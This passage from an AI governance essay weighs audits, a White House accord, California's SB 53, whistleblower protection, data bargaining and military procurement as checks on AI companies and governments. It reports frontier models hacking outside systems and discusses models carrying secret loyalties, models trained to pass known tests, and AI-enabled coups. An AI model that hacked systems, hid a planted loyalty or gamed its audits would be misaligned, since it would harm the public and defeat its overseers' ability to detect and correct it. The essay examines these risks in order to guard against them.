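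A second review followed on 5 November, this time with extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to NPR, a related METR report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development prompted calls for regulation.

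Reviews like this could reveal a capability lead that sales figures don't show. But this one appeared almost four months after the date it covered, and a company with automated research might pull far ahead in that time.

Neither review is good evidence about secret loyalties. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low, but the public version has less than a page on this claim, compared with about twelve on the claim that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment unknown to the company. The short argument may be correct, but it gives outsiders little to check.

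### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred name for AI. As Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

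1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

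The first two layers depend on managers listening to their staff. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The outside auditor can report a problem, but the accord does not give the public a right to read the report.

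Only the board committee has authority over a chief executive, and boards have not always been able to use that authority. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within a week after more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors who are supposed to oversee him. The OpenAI episode also shows how much power employees have while a company needs them. Employees could also use that power to oppose a chief executive, but they would lose it if AI did their jobs.

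A company that ignored the accord would break no new law. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. A regulator might accuse a company of deception for falsely claiming to have had an audit, but could not use the accord to require one. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. If Congress took Sacks's view, the accord could delay a law giving someone the power to enforce the same four layers.

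The accord offers critics of Big Tech even less. Its reported terms do not cover pay algorithms, cloud contracts or decisions about benefits. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which gives the largest of them a chance to write standards that suit their own products.

### Disclosure and whistleblowing

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes legal duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest rules apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents, and regularly give a state agency, but not the public, summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

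California's attorney general can sue a company that breaks these rules or does not follow its own plan. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company large enough to face the strictest rules. The law does not let officials stop a dangerous model if its developer has disclosed everything the law requires.

The reports on internal models are the part of the law most useful against a coup, because a company could otherwise keep a large capability lead secret. But the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in certain ways, such as by helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction, committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. A bloodless coup with obedient AI might not qualify. The definition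 also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so a company would not have to assess the risk of a president lawfully using its AI to weaken his opponents. And because better algorithms have driven much of AI's recent progress, a dangerous model may need fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

SB 53 also protects employees whose work involves managing the most serious safety risks when they report those risks to the state attorney general or federal authorities. It requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. Other employees must rely on general whistleblower law, which mostly protects people who report illegal conduct. As *AI-enabled coups* points out, inserting a secret loyalty may not be illegal. Congress or a state could close that gap by banning secret loyalties and protecting anyone who reports one, including contractors.

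Protecting whistleblowers would address both worries better than most of these measures. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave regulators and journalists thousands of internal documents, including research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. The same protection could cover an engineer who found a hidden instruction in a military model. But whistleblowers can only supply information, and someone else has to act on it. Whistleblowing also fails if a plotter has replaced everyone who might object. *AI-enabled coups* suggests training AI systems to alert outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup, though a plotter who controlled the training could remove that behaviour.

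State laws may not last either. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill would have overridden so much state law that passing it would not clearly have been better than passing nothing.

### Bargaining over data

To address economic power directly, Vincent and colleagues propose that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users pool the rights to their information and appoint organisations to negotiate with AI companies. One newspaper has little leverage, because a company can train its model without that paper's articles. Hundreds of newspapers negotiating together could ask for payment, reports on how the company used their work, or limits on what it did with the resulting model.

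American screenwriters showed in 2023 that collective bargaining can win limits on AI. After a 148-day strike, they got a contract under which studios cannot force them to use AI. But they were bargaining with studios that still needed writers, and the contract left open whether companies could train AI on scripts.

Freelance writers and artists who bargain jointly over data could also run into antitrust law. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to defend poor clients until the city paid them more. Vincent and colleagues therefore want regulators to declare such bargaining legal. Critics who distrust an antitrust exemption for AI companies could consistently support this one, because it would strengthen the weaker side of the market. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that bargaining groups could become harmful cartels too, so supporters would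 still have to guard against abuse.

Bargaining would do little to stop a coup directly. Companies have already trained models on much of the world's public writing, and withdrawing it from future training would not disable those models. A data contract could forbid military use, but someone prepared to overthrow the government would hardly worry about a lawsuit. Vincent and colleagues expect bargaining to keep money and power from concentrating among the least careful actors, which might make it less likely that one company gets far ahead, but this would take years.

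The proposal could help auditors more directly. They need test material that a model has not already seen, and groups that held unpublished data could provide it. That might make it harder for a company to train a model to pass a known test, but auditors would still not know which question would expose a secret loyalty.

### Checks on the government's own AI

Most of these measures examine companies, although the person most likely to attempt a seizure of power may be a president. Officials have also been secretive about their own role in regulating AI. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI companies were unhappy that the government had not published its rules for frontier models.

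*AI-enabled coups* recommends sharing information about the most advanced systems with legislators from all the major parties, not just with the president's officials. It also proposes that orders to military AI pass through several officers or need several senior officials' approval, with judges possibly able to veto them. Congress could make these measures conditions of military funding and withhold money if the Pentagon did not comply. Congress, which is outside the executive branch, would then have the power to compel a change, as long as the president still depended on it for money.

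Buying weapons from several suppliers would partly address both worries. It would keep any one company from dictating terms to the government, and it would make it harder for an AI's secret loyalty to spread through a whole army. But such a loyalty could still spread that far if all the suppliers used the same company's AI to design their weapons.

Davidson and his co-authors are especially hopeful about contracts between companies and governments, because a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms by itself. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has since weakened that hope, because the department could turn to other suppliers. The same limits on use would be harder to avoid if Congress wrote them into law for every supplier.

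### Whether voluntary audits only help the companies' image

Critics can object that this outside evaluation makes companies look accountable while leaving every decision with them. The companies choose the evaluators, set the terms of access and can end the arrangement. Anthropic is paying one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, whose business includes helping customers deploy AI. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

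The Enron scandal shows why it matters how evaluators are paid. In 2000 the energy company paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Andersen approved accounts that hid huge debts, and investors trusted those accounts until Enron collapsed the following year. An AI evaluator that depended on one customer could face similar pressure. A reassuring report might do more harm than no report if it persuaded legislators that they need not act.

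Supporters can reply that the early evaluations have not been flattering. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's case for its own safety, and METR's findings on automated research gave campaigners new reasons to demand a law. Legislators also need skilled evaluators before they can make evaluation compulsory. Amodei wants the law to require outside testing and embedded evaluators, so Anthropic, at least, is not presenting its voluntary scheme as a substitute for legislation.

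After Enron collapsed, Congress strengthened auditing in 2002 by restricting the consulting that auditors could do for the companies they audited and creating a board to inspect the auditors, funded by a levy on companies. A similar levy could fund AI evaluators. A public body could assign them to companies and suspend a model if its developer refused access. Critics would benefit if that body could also order changes to systems that set people's pay or benefits. The evaluators would need courts and legislators to oversee the body, because a president who controlled it could choose inspectors who would overlook a model's loyalty to him.
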